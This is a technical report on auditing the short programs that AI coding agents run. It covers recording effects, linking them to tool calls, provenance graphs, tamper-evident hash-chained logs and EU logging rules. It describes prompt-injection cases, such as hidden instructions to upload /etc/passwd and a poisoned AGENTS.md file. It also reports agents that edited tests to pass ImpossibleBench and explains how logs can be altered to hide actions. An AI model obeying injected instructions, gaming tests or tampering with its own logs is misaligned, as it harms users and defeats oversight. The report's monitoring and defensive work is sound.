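Agents' times vary so much from run to run that this test could have detected only a large effect. In one security task, the median time was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 without, and even that 32% gap wasn't statistically significant. The researchers estimate that confirming the differences they saw would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. Any slowdown is probably too small for a user to notice among the normal variation, but the experiment doesn't rule one out. It measured only time, not lost events.

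### How complete the record is

Bühler and colleagues call AgentSpy's evidence "complete" at the operating system boundary, meaning that it includes every program started, file accessed and host contacted, but their exclusions narrow this claim.

AgentSpy leaves out most calls on files that are already open, because these calls are frequent and the log already has the file's name. The resulting log is enough for a list of files but not for a full account of what happened to them. For example, it can show that a program opened `config.json` for writing, but not whether the program wrote anything.

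The audit rules cover only the agent's user account and processes descended from the agent, so the log omits what background services do at the agent's request.

Recording starts after the last preparation step and stops before AgentSpy collects the results, which keeps AgentSpy's own work out of the log. But preparation includes installing the software a task needs, and installers can run their own code. A malicious package could act during installation without being logged.

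The researchers excluded frequent system calls and tested only one harness and four models. Within these limits, and if auditd loses no records, AgentSpy should record every program, file and host that the agent's own processes used while the agent worked.

These exclusions would matter little for the order summary. Its log would lack the printed "done" and the number of bytes sent, but Zeek would normally supply the byte count. If the program had scheduled the upload for an hour later, the upload would never have happened, because AgentSpy shuts down the microVM after the run.

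## Linking each effect to the code and the request

A kernel log can show that process 4101 connected to the reporting site, but it contains neither the code that the agent wrote nor the request behind it. Attribution means linking a recorded effect to the process, tool call and request that caused it. For the order summary's upload, the chain looks like this (the tool call's identifier is made up):

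| Link | In the example | What connects it to the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Connection to 203.0.113.10 at 0.140 seconds | The process number in the kernel's entry |
| Process | python3 (4101), started by the shell (4100) | A note from the harness that it started 4100 for this call |
| Tool call | `toolu_7f`, the command with the heredoc | The same identifier in the model's message |
| Model message | The response that requested the command | Its place in the trajectory |
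| User request | "Send the current order totals to the reporting site" | |

The trajectory already connects the tool call, the message and the request. The link between the process and the tool call is weaker, because the kernel logs process numbers, the harness logs tool call identifiers, and normally neither log contains both.

In Claude Code, each tool call has an identifier that appears in the trajectory, the telemetry and the data that hooks receive. All telemetry events between one prompt and the next also share a prompt identifier. Claude Code logs a prompt event even for turns it starts on its own, so a prompt identifier doesn't prove that a person typed something. Anthropic warns that the trajectory's format can change with any release, so a program that joins the trajectory to the telemetry may stop working after an update.

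### Joining a process to a tool call

Process ancestry is the most reliable simple way to join the records. The kernel's entry for the upload contains the process number 4101, and the entry for that process's start lists its parent as 4100, the shell. The shell's parent is the harness. If the harness recorded which tool call it started 4100 for, the upload can be linked to that call. Otherwise, ancestry can't identify the call, because the harness started the shells for every tool call in the session.

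A time window can then help, and Claude Code's telemetry provides one by recording when a call finished and how long it took. If the call ran from 0.000 to 0.330 seconds, the upload falls inside that window, but so does anything else the machine did in that time. Matching by time therefore works better for choosing among the harness's own shells than for searching a whole busy machine.

The harness can also pass an identifier to the processes it starts, in an environment variable that child processes normally inherit. When Claude Code's tracing feature is on (it is in beta and off by default), each shell receives a `TRACEPARENT` variable that identifies the tool call's execution. Python inherits the variable from the shell, and gzip inherits it from Python.

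The recorder still has to save the environment variable that holds the identifier. A Python audit hook can read it with one line of code, but the Linux audit subsystem records a program's arguments and not its environment. A program can also start a child process with a different environment, so a process without the identifier may still belong to the agent.

### A fingerprint of the source

These joins link an effect to a tool call, but by the time someone investigates, the harness may have deleted the trajectory, and the telemetry may contain only the first 512 characters of the command. The effect record would then show what a program did, but nobody could identify its code.

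A small log entry can close much of this gap. When the harness starts a shell for a tool call, it can save a hash of the source text with the tool call's identifier and the number of the root process, which is the first process it starts for that call:

```
{"tool_call": "toolu_7f", "root_pid": 4100, "root_start": 88213.41,
 "source_sha256": "c41d...", "source_chars": 454}
```

The record includes the process's start time because Linux reuses process numbers. The simplest text to hash is the whole command, since the harness has it before anything runs. That hash doesn't cover values the shell fills in or a script the command downloads, but a recorder inside Python can add an entry with the hash of the text that Python compiled.

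Nobody can turn a hash back into code, so someone has to keep a copy of the source. An auditor can hash any copy, whether it comes from a trajectory, a hook's archive or the company that runs the model, and compare the result with the recorded hash. If the two match, the copy is the text the harness passed on for process 4100. If they don't, the copy is incomplete or someone has changed it.

The hash also groups runs of identical code. If the same script ran forty times in a month and contacted an unfamiliar server once, comparing the effect records under its hash would reveal that run. The grouping fails when an agent rewrites a script with small changes, as agents often do.

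At about 200 bytes an entry, all 462,448 tool calls in Monperrus's collection would need roughly 92 MB.

### Cases that break the simple joins

The table shows how each join copes with four awkward situations.

| Situation | Process ancestry | Time window | Inherited identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tool calls run at once | Works if each has its own shell | Ambiguous | Works if each has its own shell |
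| A background job outlives its call | Works if the recorder logged the job's start | Fails | Works |
| One interpreter serves many calls | Leads only to the interpreter | Works if calls run one at a time | Leads at most to the call that started the interpreter |
| A shared service does the work | Leads to the service | Gives a hint | Fails |

**Simultaneous calls.** Suppose the agent runs the order summary while another of its programs deletes old reports. Both calls' time windows contain the summary's upload and the deletions, but each program descends from its own shell, so ancestry shows which program did what. A single call can start many programs. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of how agent frameworks use a computer's resources, found medians between 3.0 and 117.2 program starts per tool call, depending on the framework. Some frameworks run certain tools inside the harness's own process.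 Ancestry can't separate two such calls, so the harness has to log which call opened which file.

**Background jobs.** If a command ends with `&`, the shell starts the program in the background, and the tool call can return while the program is still running. When the shell exits, Linux gives the program a new parent, often systemd, which starts and manages services. A recorder that looks up the parent after the shell exits will find the new parent, but one that logged the program's start will still have the original, process 4100.

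Linux control groups offer another way to keep such a job linked to its call. A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, and a child process normally stays in its parent's group after the parent exits. *AgentCgroup* (2026) uses these groups to limit the memory and processor time of agents' tools, but a group for each tool call would also help an auditor trace a process to its call. *TideSand* (2026) ported that design to its own sandboxes but couldn't create a group for each call because of how its containers start commands. It used one group for the whole sandbox instead, which would identify the sandbox but not the call.

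In a notebook session, one long-lived interpreter process runs every cell, so a process ID alone can't identify the cell that caused an effect. Jupyter, a widely used notebook system, links output to requests by copying each request's header into the messages that result from it. A recorder inside the interpreter could attach the same request identifier to file and network events.

Background threads complicate this, because a thread can keep working while later cells run. In *How to fetch the output of ipython kernel background thread*, Zhang (2017) asked about output from such a thread, and a Jupyter developer replied that the software would always associate it with the most recently executed cell. Newer versions can keep the output with the cell that started the thread, but only if the programmer asks for this. An effect recorder that relied on the current cell would link a thread's file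 deletion to the wrong cell in the same way.

Linking an effect to the correct cell may not be enough, because a cell can use values that earlier cells left in memory. The auditor needs the source code of every cell run since the interpreter started.

**Shared services.** The processes in a Docker container descend from Docker's background service, not the agent. ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman* contrasts this with Podman, a similar tool that starts containers as its own child processes. Linux gives each user a login identifier that child processes inherit, so with Podman the audit log can link activity in a container to the user who started it. Services that systemd starts have no login identifier. In a bug report about Docker, Paris (2015) notes that the value 4294967295 in the log means the identifier is unset.

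Podman preserves the ancestry join. The login identifier alone is a poor substitute, because an agent that runs under a developer's account has the developer's identifier, so the audit log would attribute the agent's work to the developer. With Docker, the harness could require each new container to have a label containing the tool call's identifier, which the auditor could look up in Docker's records.

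### The provenance graph

An auditor who has linked an upload to a request still has to find out where the data came from by following it through files and processes. A provenance graph helps by showing processes, files and network connections as points and the events between them as arrows. A read is an arrow from the file to the process, and a write is an arrow from the process to the file.

To trace the upload, software starts at the connection and reads the effect record backwards, keeping only events that could have affected something already in the graph. For the order summary, the data follows this path:

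```
orders.csv -> python3 -> /tmp/s.json -> gzip -> /tmp/s.json.gz -> python3 -> reports.example.com
```

The deletion of `/tmp/s.json.gz` is excluded because it happened after the upload. Caper's rule would miss the case where gzip compresses `orders.csv` directly, but the graph covers it because the path then runs from the orders through gzip to the upload.

Python appears twice in the path because a single point for it would create a loop, in which Python and the compressed file depend on each other. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) describes how to avoid such loops by creating a new version of a process or file as information flows through it. The paper also warns that a missing event can break a path and a wrong one can make an uninvolved process look responsible. If the recorder lost the entry showing that gzip read `/tmp/s.json`, the data trail would stop at gzip.

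### Why dependencies multiply

The graph treats everything a process has read as a possible source of everything it writes later. A program that reads 40 files and then writes 10 has 400 possible links between inputs and outputs, even if each output depends on only one input. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu give the example of a user who kept an email program and the Firefox browser open. In 29 minutes the user visited 11 websites and read 14 emails, one of which had a link to malware. Tracing the malware back through the Linux audit log produced a graph with 354 arrows. Firefox alone had 225 connections, any of which could have delivered the file.

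Firefox queued the file before writing it to disk, and 21 harmless connections were active in the meantime. Choosing the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the file's source.

Lee and colleagues instead divided each long-running program into units, usually one for each pass through the loop that handles an email, a web page or another event. They also logged when one unit passed work to another. The resulting graph had 23 arrows, few enough for people to work with, and still contained the email and the malicious site. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), graphs can exceed a million arrows, while managers who handle security monitoring products want about 10 to 100.

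Lee and colleagues note that short programs rarely have this problem because the whole run is usually a single task. That helps with ephemeral programs, of which the order summary is typical. The harness, however, is a long-running process. During a session, it receives every prompt, file and web page that the agent reads, and it starts every shell. A simple graph would therefore make the upload depend on all of those inputs.

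The harness's work divides naturally into tool calls, and the source hash entry marks where each one starts. This division works for following data through the programs, but it can hide what influenced the agent. An instruction from a web page usually stays in the model's context, so it can affect a command ten tool calls later.

### AgentSight

AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, links model messages to effects without help from the harness. It captures the traffic between the agent and the model in readable form and records system calls on the same machine. To match them, it combines three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and whether text from the response, such as a file name, appears in the system call's arguments.

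For the order summary, `orders.csv` and `/tmp/s.json` appear in both the model's response and the system calls. The connection call doesn't contain the host name, so linking the upload would depend mainly on process ancestry and timing. If the harness waited ten seconds for the user's permission, every effect would fall outside the time window. Process ancestry would still link the effects to the agent, and the file names could still identify the response.

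A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour. In the test with the hidden instruction to send `/etc/passwd`, AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal. Another test showed a research agent repeating the same failing web search. In a third, the trace showed that some of the six coding agents were waiting for others to release files.

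These cases show that the joins can produce a trace short enough to read. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the links were correct or how often the second model raises a false alarm on ordinary work.

### AgentLoupe

AgentSight follows only the agent's own process tree, so it misses jobs the agent schedules for later. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, addresses this by keeping a label in the kernel for each process, file and network connection that the agent's work reaches.

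When a process sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe labels the process with a chain number, which its child processes inherit. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or executes the file. Network connections pass labels on in a similar way.

Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. When the scheduler later opened and ran the script, the new process and the connection it made both received the label. The 165-entry record linked the connection back to the user's request. In the other test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. In a later session, an agent followed the instruction after an ordinary request, and the label on the file linked the two sessions.

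Labels could spread until they covered most of the machine, so AgentLoupe limits their spread. Each prompt gets a new chain number with a pointer to the earlier chain, and an older label can't replace a newer one. AgentLoupe also blocks labels from other sessions but logs each blocked transfer.

Most of AgentLoupe's slowdown of up to 8% came from the labels. With label spreading turned off, running time changed by −0.1% to 3.1% across the three test tasks. Each figure is based on five runs, and small differences may be due to chance.

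Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to arrive. A program receives a file's label just by opening the file, so a backup program that opens the agent's files could pass the label on to unrelated copies unless the limits stopped it.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, giving a process a file's label only after the process has read data from that file. The system reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs of one prepared scenario, which included a renamed file and a reader outside the agent's process tree. But its file labels disappear when the machine restarts and can disappear when memory runs short, so a job scheduled for next week could lose its link to the request.

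### EPISTEME

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) has the agent explain each tool call before it runs. Its harness requires two extra fields with every shell command. One is a type from a fixed list of seven: collecting information, testing a hypothesis, verifying, setting up, changing state, reverting and cleaning up. The other is a reason of at least 20 characters. The harness rejects a command if either field is missing.

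For each call, the harness compares snapshots of the agent's workspace and checks the changes against the declared type. For example, if a command declared as collecting information changes a file, the harness records a contradiction in its journal, which it keeps outside the workspace, where the agent can't edit it.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the design on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In 49 of the 400 completed runs, the agent either changed the tests or tailored its code to them.

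| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| A declared reason disclosed it | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| File changes contradicted a declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The journal exposed 44 of the cheating runs (90%), and in all 44 the agent had disclosed the cheat in a reason it gave. Checking the declared types against file changes exposed no additional runs. This may be because agents did most of their editing with file tools, for which the harness assigns the type, so the agents made no claim that the file changes could contradict.

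The check is more relevant to ephemeral programs because they run through the shell tool. The two models declared 96.3% of their 3,714 shell commands read-only, and a harness can check those declarations against an effect record. File hashes are too weak a test for the order summary, which leaves the workspace unchanged. If EPISTEME allowed network access, which the prototype blocks, the agent could declare that the program collects information, and the hashes would not show that it also sent data. An honest declaration of changing state would produce a warning because no file changed. With an effect record, the harness could flag the false declaration as soon as the program sent data.

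### Cause and intent

A complete chain shows which request the agent was working on when it caused an effect, but not why the model chose that action. In Zheng and colleagues' attack, the chain correctly links the upload of `/etc/passwd` to the user's request, although the user never asked for the upload. The trajectory would also show that the agent read the hidden instruction before uploading the file. That makes the instruction the likely cause, although the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

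*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, explicitly says that its links describe how records relate to one another and makes no claim about what caused the model's choice. It contrasts this with AttriGuard, a system that replays the agent's decision under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted content. If the model stops proposing the upload when the web page is removed from its input, the page was probably the cause. A convincing test needs several replays because models can answer differently each time. The harness must also have kept everything the model received.

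Tracing the values in a command takes less work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, recommends connecting each argument of a tool call to its source. For the order summary, an auditor could search the trajectory for the first appearance of `reports.example.com`. If the address came from the user or the company's settings, the upload is probably what the user wanted. If it first appeared in a web page, the auditor should investigate further.

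A declared reason adds the agent's own explanation, recorded before the outcome was known. A reason such as "Send the order totals that the user asked for" makes the program easier to interpret and gives the auditor a specific claim to check. If the program then reads a private key, the explanation is plainly incomplete.

However, the same model writes both the reason and the command, under the same influences. A hidden instruction can supply a harmless-sounding reason along with the harmful command, much as the attack on Zheng and colleagues' agent presented the theft as a step in the build. A reason can also be true and still leave out what matters. In one of the cheating runs that EPISTEME failed to expose, the agent wrote "The test expecting 0 is incorrect" and then edited the test without having said it would.

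That experiment did not reward the agents for hiding what they did, so the 90% figure may not hold for an agent that has a reason to conceal its actions. Bobadilla and colleagues write, "Declarations do not make an agent honest". When a declared reason conflicts with the effect record, the auditor should rely on the record for what happened and keep the reason as evidence of how the agent presented it.

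## Protecting the record and deciding what to keep

Tracing an upload back to a request works only if the log entries are reliable. Suppose that an auditor finds no entry for a connection to an unfamiliar server. The order summary may never have made one. But the program could also have deleted the entry, an administrator could have edited the log a week later, or the recorder could have missed the event. To rule these out, the log needs three separate properties:

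| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The party under observation can't write to the log | The program deletes its own entry |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered an entry since the recorder wrote it | Someone changes the host name in an old entry |
| Completeness | No entry is missing | The recorder drops an event, or someone removes its entry |

A log can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a log on a locked server may be independent and unaltered but incomplete, because the recorder lost events under heavy load.

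### Keeping the agent away from the log

In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, Sharif (2026) points out that an agent that writes its own log could omit or change entries without anyone outside noticing. The programs it runs could do the same. Claude Code keeps its trajectory in the user's home directory, and its shell commands normally run under that user's account. Unless a sandbox prevents it, any ephemeral program can therefore edit the trajectory that contains its own source.

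The usual remedy is to run the recorder under a different account, or outside the agent's container, and send each entry immediately to another machine that accepts new entries but no changes. An agent that gains administrator rights could then switch the recorder off, but it couldn't change the entries already sent. Sharif suggests that the recorder be a gateway, a helper process next to the agent, or an external monitoring system.

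The recorder can also sign its entries with a private key, since anyone can compute a hash but only the key's holder can produce the signature. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another proposed design, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent without the key can't forge them. The basic signing procedure in Sharif's format uses the agent's own key. Software that can use that key can rewrite an entry and sign the new version, so an independent recorder should have its own key, as Sharif recommends.

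Whether a log is independent also depends on who relies on it. If a company runs an agent and keeps the log out of the agent's reach, the company can treat the log as independent. Its customers can't, because for them the company is the party under observation, and it controls the log.

### Linking entries in a hash chain

A hash chain makes later edits visible. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

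```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is entry number *i*, `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `||` joins two pieces of text. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, `h_0`, such as a string of zeros.

Suppose that a version of the order summary contacted the unknown server `files.example.net`. Three entries from its log might look like this, with short, made-up hashes:

| *i* | Entry | Stored hash |
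|---|---|---|
| 1 | python3 opened `orders.csv` | `3fa1` |
| 2 | python3 connected to `files.example.net` | `9c07` |
| 3 | python3 deleted `/tmp/s.json.gz` | `51de` |

Someone now changes the host in the second entry to `reports.example.com`. When an auditor recomputes the hash from `3fa1` and the new text, the result is `e824`, which doesn't match the stored `9c07`. The editor could replace the stored hash with `e824`, but then the third entry's hash wouldn't match either. Computed from `e824` and the entry's unchanged text, it is `07b3` instead of the stored `51de`. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every hash from the second entry to the end of the log.

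Many log formats store entries as JSON, which can list the same fields in different orders. Sharif's format therefore converts each entry to a standard form before hashing it. Without this step, a log that a program had only reformatted would look tampered with.

In Sharif's format, each record stores the hash of the record before it, and each session ends with a closing record that also stores a combined hash of all the earlier ones. No later record stores a hash of the closing record, so detecting an edit to the closing record requires a signature or a copy kept elsewhere.

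### What an outside witness adds

Computing the hashes doesn't require a secret, so whoever holds the log can rebuild it. An owner who wants to hide the connection can remove the second entry and recompute the hash of the third, which records the deletion of `/tmp/s.json.gz`, using the first entry's hash, `3fa1`. The third entry then has a new hash, say `b26c`. The log passes every check, and no one can tell from the chain alone that it once had three entries instead of two.

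Brian Kuan's *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, addresses this by periodically sending the number of entries and the latest hash to a witness. In the example, the witness holds the number 3 and the hash `51de`. The shortened log has only two entries, so the auditor knows one is missing. If the owner adds a harmless entry to restore the count, the third hash will still differ from `51de`. The check also works after the log has grown, because the auditor can recompute the first three hashes and compare the third with `51de`.

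The witness never receives the entries, so a company can use one without sharing customer data with it. But the witness has to be outside the owner's control. Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record* explains that a witness a company runs itself proves nothing to the company's customers. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, but the example still supports it.

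A vendor that runs *halo-record* can still edit the audit file, but with a trusted witness, other people can find out if it does. The package's page therefore goes too far in describing it as an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit".

A witness protects only the entries that existed when the recorder last reported to it. If the recorder reports once an hour, the owner has up to an hour to remove an entry and rebuild the chain. An ephemeral program may finish in less than a second, so if the evidence must be strong, the harness should report after each tool call.

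A witness also can't reveal an event that the recorder never logged. A kernel recorder that counts its lost events can at least write that number into the chain. Writing one record before an action and another after it also helps. Sharif requires this in high-risk systems for any action that changes something outside the agent. If the program crashes the machine, the first record survives and the missing second one shows where the log stops.

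Sharif's format can include a time stamp from an outside authority, which proves that a record existed by a certain time. An owner who rebuilds Tuesday's log on Friday can't obtain a new stamp dated Tuesday. Without a stamp, the time of writing is only the recorder's claim, which can be wrong. In Sharif's own worked example, a record marked as written before execution already contains the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which couldn't be known until the call ended. Each stamp takes roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to stamp records in batches.

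### Hashing each line separately

Some logs use hashes without linking them. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, presents Rel(AI)Build, a tool for managing the instructions and permissions that companies give their agents. The paper, from June 2026, calls the tool's audit log "hash-chained". According to its description and pseudocode, however, each line contains a hash of its own content only:

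```
h_i = H(r_i)
```

Someone who changes the second entry can compute its new hash and leave the other two lines alone. Deleting the entry is even easier, because the two remaining lines still match their hashes. The differences between the methods are as follows, for an entry in the middle of a log:

| What happens | Lines hashed separately | Hash chain | Chain with an outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|
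| Someone edits the entry but no hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits the entry and updates its hash | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes the entry | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes the entry and rebuilds the rest | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the witness had already covered it |
| The recorder never writes the entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

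Separate hashes can still catch a damaged file or a careless edit. Madatha acknowledges the tool's integrity controls don't defend against someone with privileged access to the developer's machine. The paper's tests covered altered downloads, excessive permissions and forbidden commands, but not edited or deleted log lines.

Chaining the hashes in this design would take very little extra work, since the recorder only has to include the previous hash when it computes the next one. Sharif estimates that a SHA-256 hash takes about 0.01 milliseconds per record.

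### What the current formats record

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is still an individual proposal. The IETF lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual draft outside any of its publication streams. The August version is also named as an individual draft and expires in February 2027 unless an update replaces it.

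Sharif's proposal also has many competitors. The IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another draft from August, lists at least six other proposals for recording what agents do. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) offer one more in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual draft updated in September. A company that picks a format now can't assume that its choice will become the standard.

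Sharif's format has seven types of record: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegation to other agents, escalation to a person, errors, and events such as the start of a session. For the order summary, the main records would look roughly like this, with many fields left out:

```
{"action_type": "tool_call", "action_detail":
  {"tool_name": "Bash", "parameters_hash": "5b20..."}}
{"action_type": "tool_response", "action_detail":
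  {"tool_name": "Bash", "response_hash": "e19a...", "response_size": 5}}
```

The format has no fields for the files a program opened, the hosts it contacted or the processes it started. *halo-record* works at a similar level, for example through a Claude Code hook that runs after each tool call.

A log can be fully protected and still miss the important events. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads a malicious instruction in a bug report, then sends the user's cloud credentials to an outside server and deletes the project's history. Its log shows only a series of normal-looking tool calls. A hash chain would protect that log but would not add the missing information.

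A harness can combine the two kinds of record by computing one hash of the complete effect record when a tool call ends and adding it to the response record in the chain. Sharif's format allows this because software is supposed to preserve unfamiliar fields in the part that describes the action. The chain then protects the whole effect record, even though it is in a separate file.

Signing one hash for the whole command also saves time. Sharif estimates that signing takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per record, so a command with 350 events would need at most 2 milliseconds for signing, instead of up to 0.7 seconds if the recorder signed each event.

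### Secrets and personal data

The more a recorder keeps, the more damage a stolen log can do. Besides the passwords in shell commands, the log may hold a copy of `orders.csv` with every customer's order. Even a list of file paths can reveal personal information if a file has a name like `maria-lopez-sick-note.pdf`.

The files around agents sometimes contain secrets. Madatha searched the configuration files of 10,008 public code repositories for 13 patterns typical of passwords and keys, and found at least one match in 318 of them (3.18%). Nobody has checked a sample of the matches by hand, so some may be false alarms. The search will also have missed secrets in other formats.

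A company has four main ways to limit what the log reveals:

| Method | What the auditor still has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: remove sensitive values | A readable entry with gaps | Misses values in unfamiliar formats |
| Hashing: store a fingerprint of the value | A way to check a copy or a guess | Doesn't hide values that are easy to guess |
| Paths without contents | Which files the program used | Names can be sensitive, and the auditor can't see what changed |
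| Short retention of full detail | Everything, for a limited time | Nothing to examine if the question comes late |

Redaction usually relies on pattern matching, which can recognise a credit card number or a cloud provider's access key because these have a fixed format. It can't reliably recognise a customer's surname in a line of Python or identify `bluebird7` as a password. *halo-record* stores a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments. Its project page says that secrets and personal data stay out "by construction", which pattern matching can't guarantee.

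Redaction can also remove evidence. If a program reads a key from `.env` and uploads it, and the recorder replaces both copies with `[removed]`, the auditor can't tell whether the program sent that key or a different one. The recorder could replace each secret with its own label, used everywhere that secret appears. The auditor would then see that the uploaded key matches the one in `.env` without learning the key itself.

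The recorder has to redact an entry before computing its hash, because removing a value later breaks the chain. But a customer may request erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, after the entry has been hashed. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a tombstone, a record that keeps the original's hash so that software can still check the records that follow. Anyone who can write to the log could also use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing record and cite privacy as the reason. The auditor would see the deletion and should ask for the customer's request.

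### Why a hash may not hide a value

Anyone who sees a stored hash can guess the input, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. In Sharif's worked example, one input's hash begins with `9f86d081884c7d65`, as does the SHA-256 hash of "test", so a reader who tries that word will find the match.

The order summary has the same weakness. The program writes a line such as `{"orders": 12, "total": 840.5}` to `/tmp/s.json`. Suppose the recorder stores a hash of that file instead of its contents, and a competitor obtains the log and knows the file's format. If the company had at most 100 orders and a total of at most 10,000, counted in cents, there are about 100 million possible files. A computer that tests ten million guesses a second would find the right one within ten seconds.

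A plain hash hides a long random access token because there are too many possible tokens to try. It works poorly for phone numbers, dates of birth, short passwords and prices.

A keyed hash is a better choice for such values. It mixes a secret key into the calculation, so outsiders without the key can't test guesses. The company still can, as can anyone who steals both the key and the log, so the key should be kept on a different machine from the log. However, a customer can no longer check a value without the key or the company's help.

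Guessing can also undermine erasure. Sharif says tombstones should keep a hash of the deleted content, if the original record had one, to prove that the content existed. If the content was short and predictable, someone could guess it and check the guess against the hash, even after the company had erased the original. Sharif acknowledges part of this problem by telling companies to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form".

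### Storage and retention

Recording each tool call takes little storage. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 10 to 20 MB daily, or 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year, and that compression would reduce this by a factor of five to ten.

Effect records are larger. In Sharif's format, a tool call normally takes two records, one for the call and one for the response, so 10,000 records correspond to about 5,000 calls. At the median log size in Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper, 5,000 calls would produce about 310 MB a day, or 114 GB a year before compression. The real total may well be higher, because a few commands produce very long logs.

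File contents can take up far more space. If `orders.csv` is 40 MB and the order summary runs 100 times a day, a recorder that copies the file every time will store 4 GB a day. The recorder can avoid most of this by storing each version of a file once, under its hash, and referring to that hash in later entries. If the file doesn't change, the 100 runs need only one 40 MB copy between them.

The contents are also the most sensitive part, so it makes sense to delete them first. For the order summary, a company could divide the material like this:

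| Material | Size | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain record, with hashes of the source and the effect record | 1 to 2 KB | Several years |
| Source text and effect record, with paths and hosts | Typically tens of KB | Six months to a year |
| Copies of `orders.csv` and the uploaded summary | Up to 40 MB | 30 days, encrypted and with few people allowed access |

These periods are only suggestions, and the right ones depend on how long after a run people usually ask about it. A company that reviews its accounts once a year needs to keep the records in the middle row for longer than six months.

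Deleting the contents or the effect record doesn't break the chain, because the chain holds only their hashes. The effect record's hash, at least, is hard to guess because the record contains exact times and process numbers. After a year, an auditor could still use that hash to check a saved copy of the record.

A company can also keep a run's contents longer when something looks wrong. If the code for the order summary contacts a new server, the harness can mark that run and exempt its contents from the 30-day limit. The rule has to flag the run before its contents are deleted, and it can only catch activity that somebody thought to look for.

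### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act also covers AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that writes short programs to rank job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that sends order totals to a reporting site is very unlikely to.

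Three articles contain the main duties:

| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | Make sure that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

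The basic requirement in the European Commission's *Article 12* is "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The 2024 text of Article 19, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. Claude Code deletes trajectories after 30 days by default, which would be too soon for any trajectory that formed part of these logs.

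None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The official text of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in the technical standards companies need to comply as one reason for the changes.

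The Act doesn't explicitly require effect records. Article 12(2), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, defines the events to log by purpose. Logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention files, network connections or processes.

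The only detailed list, in Article 12(3), covers just remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that search a crowd for a face. According to the text DATUREX reproduces, these systems' logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. None of these items is an effect record either.

A company could reasonably argue that logging the model's inputs and outputs is enough. The aai-institute's engineering guide describes Article 12(2) in roughly this way, as being about logging the inputs that lead to unwanted behaviour. That works for a system that only gives an answer, such as a credit score. The argument is weaker for an agent that runs code, because a program can delete an applicant's file and print only "done". If the log is meant to identify risky situations, leaving out the deletion seems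 to defeat that purpose. Regulators and courts haven't settled the question, but the delayed standards may.

Sharif's draft is not a reliable source for the legal details. The August version, which came more than three weeks after the amendment took effect, still gives August 2026 as the start date. It also claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement. Its checklist applies the items for biometric systems to every high-risk system.

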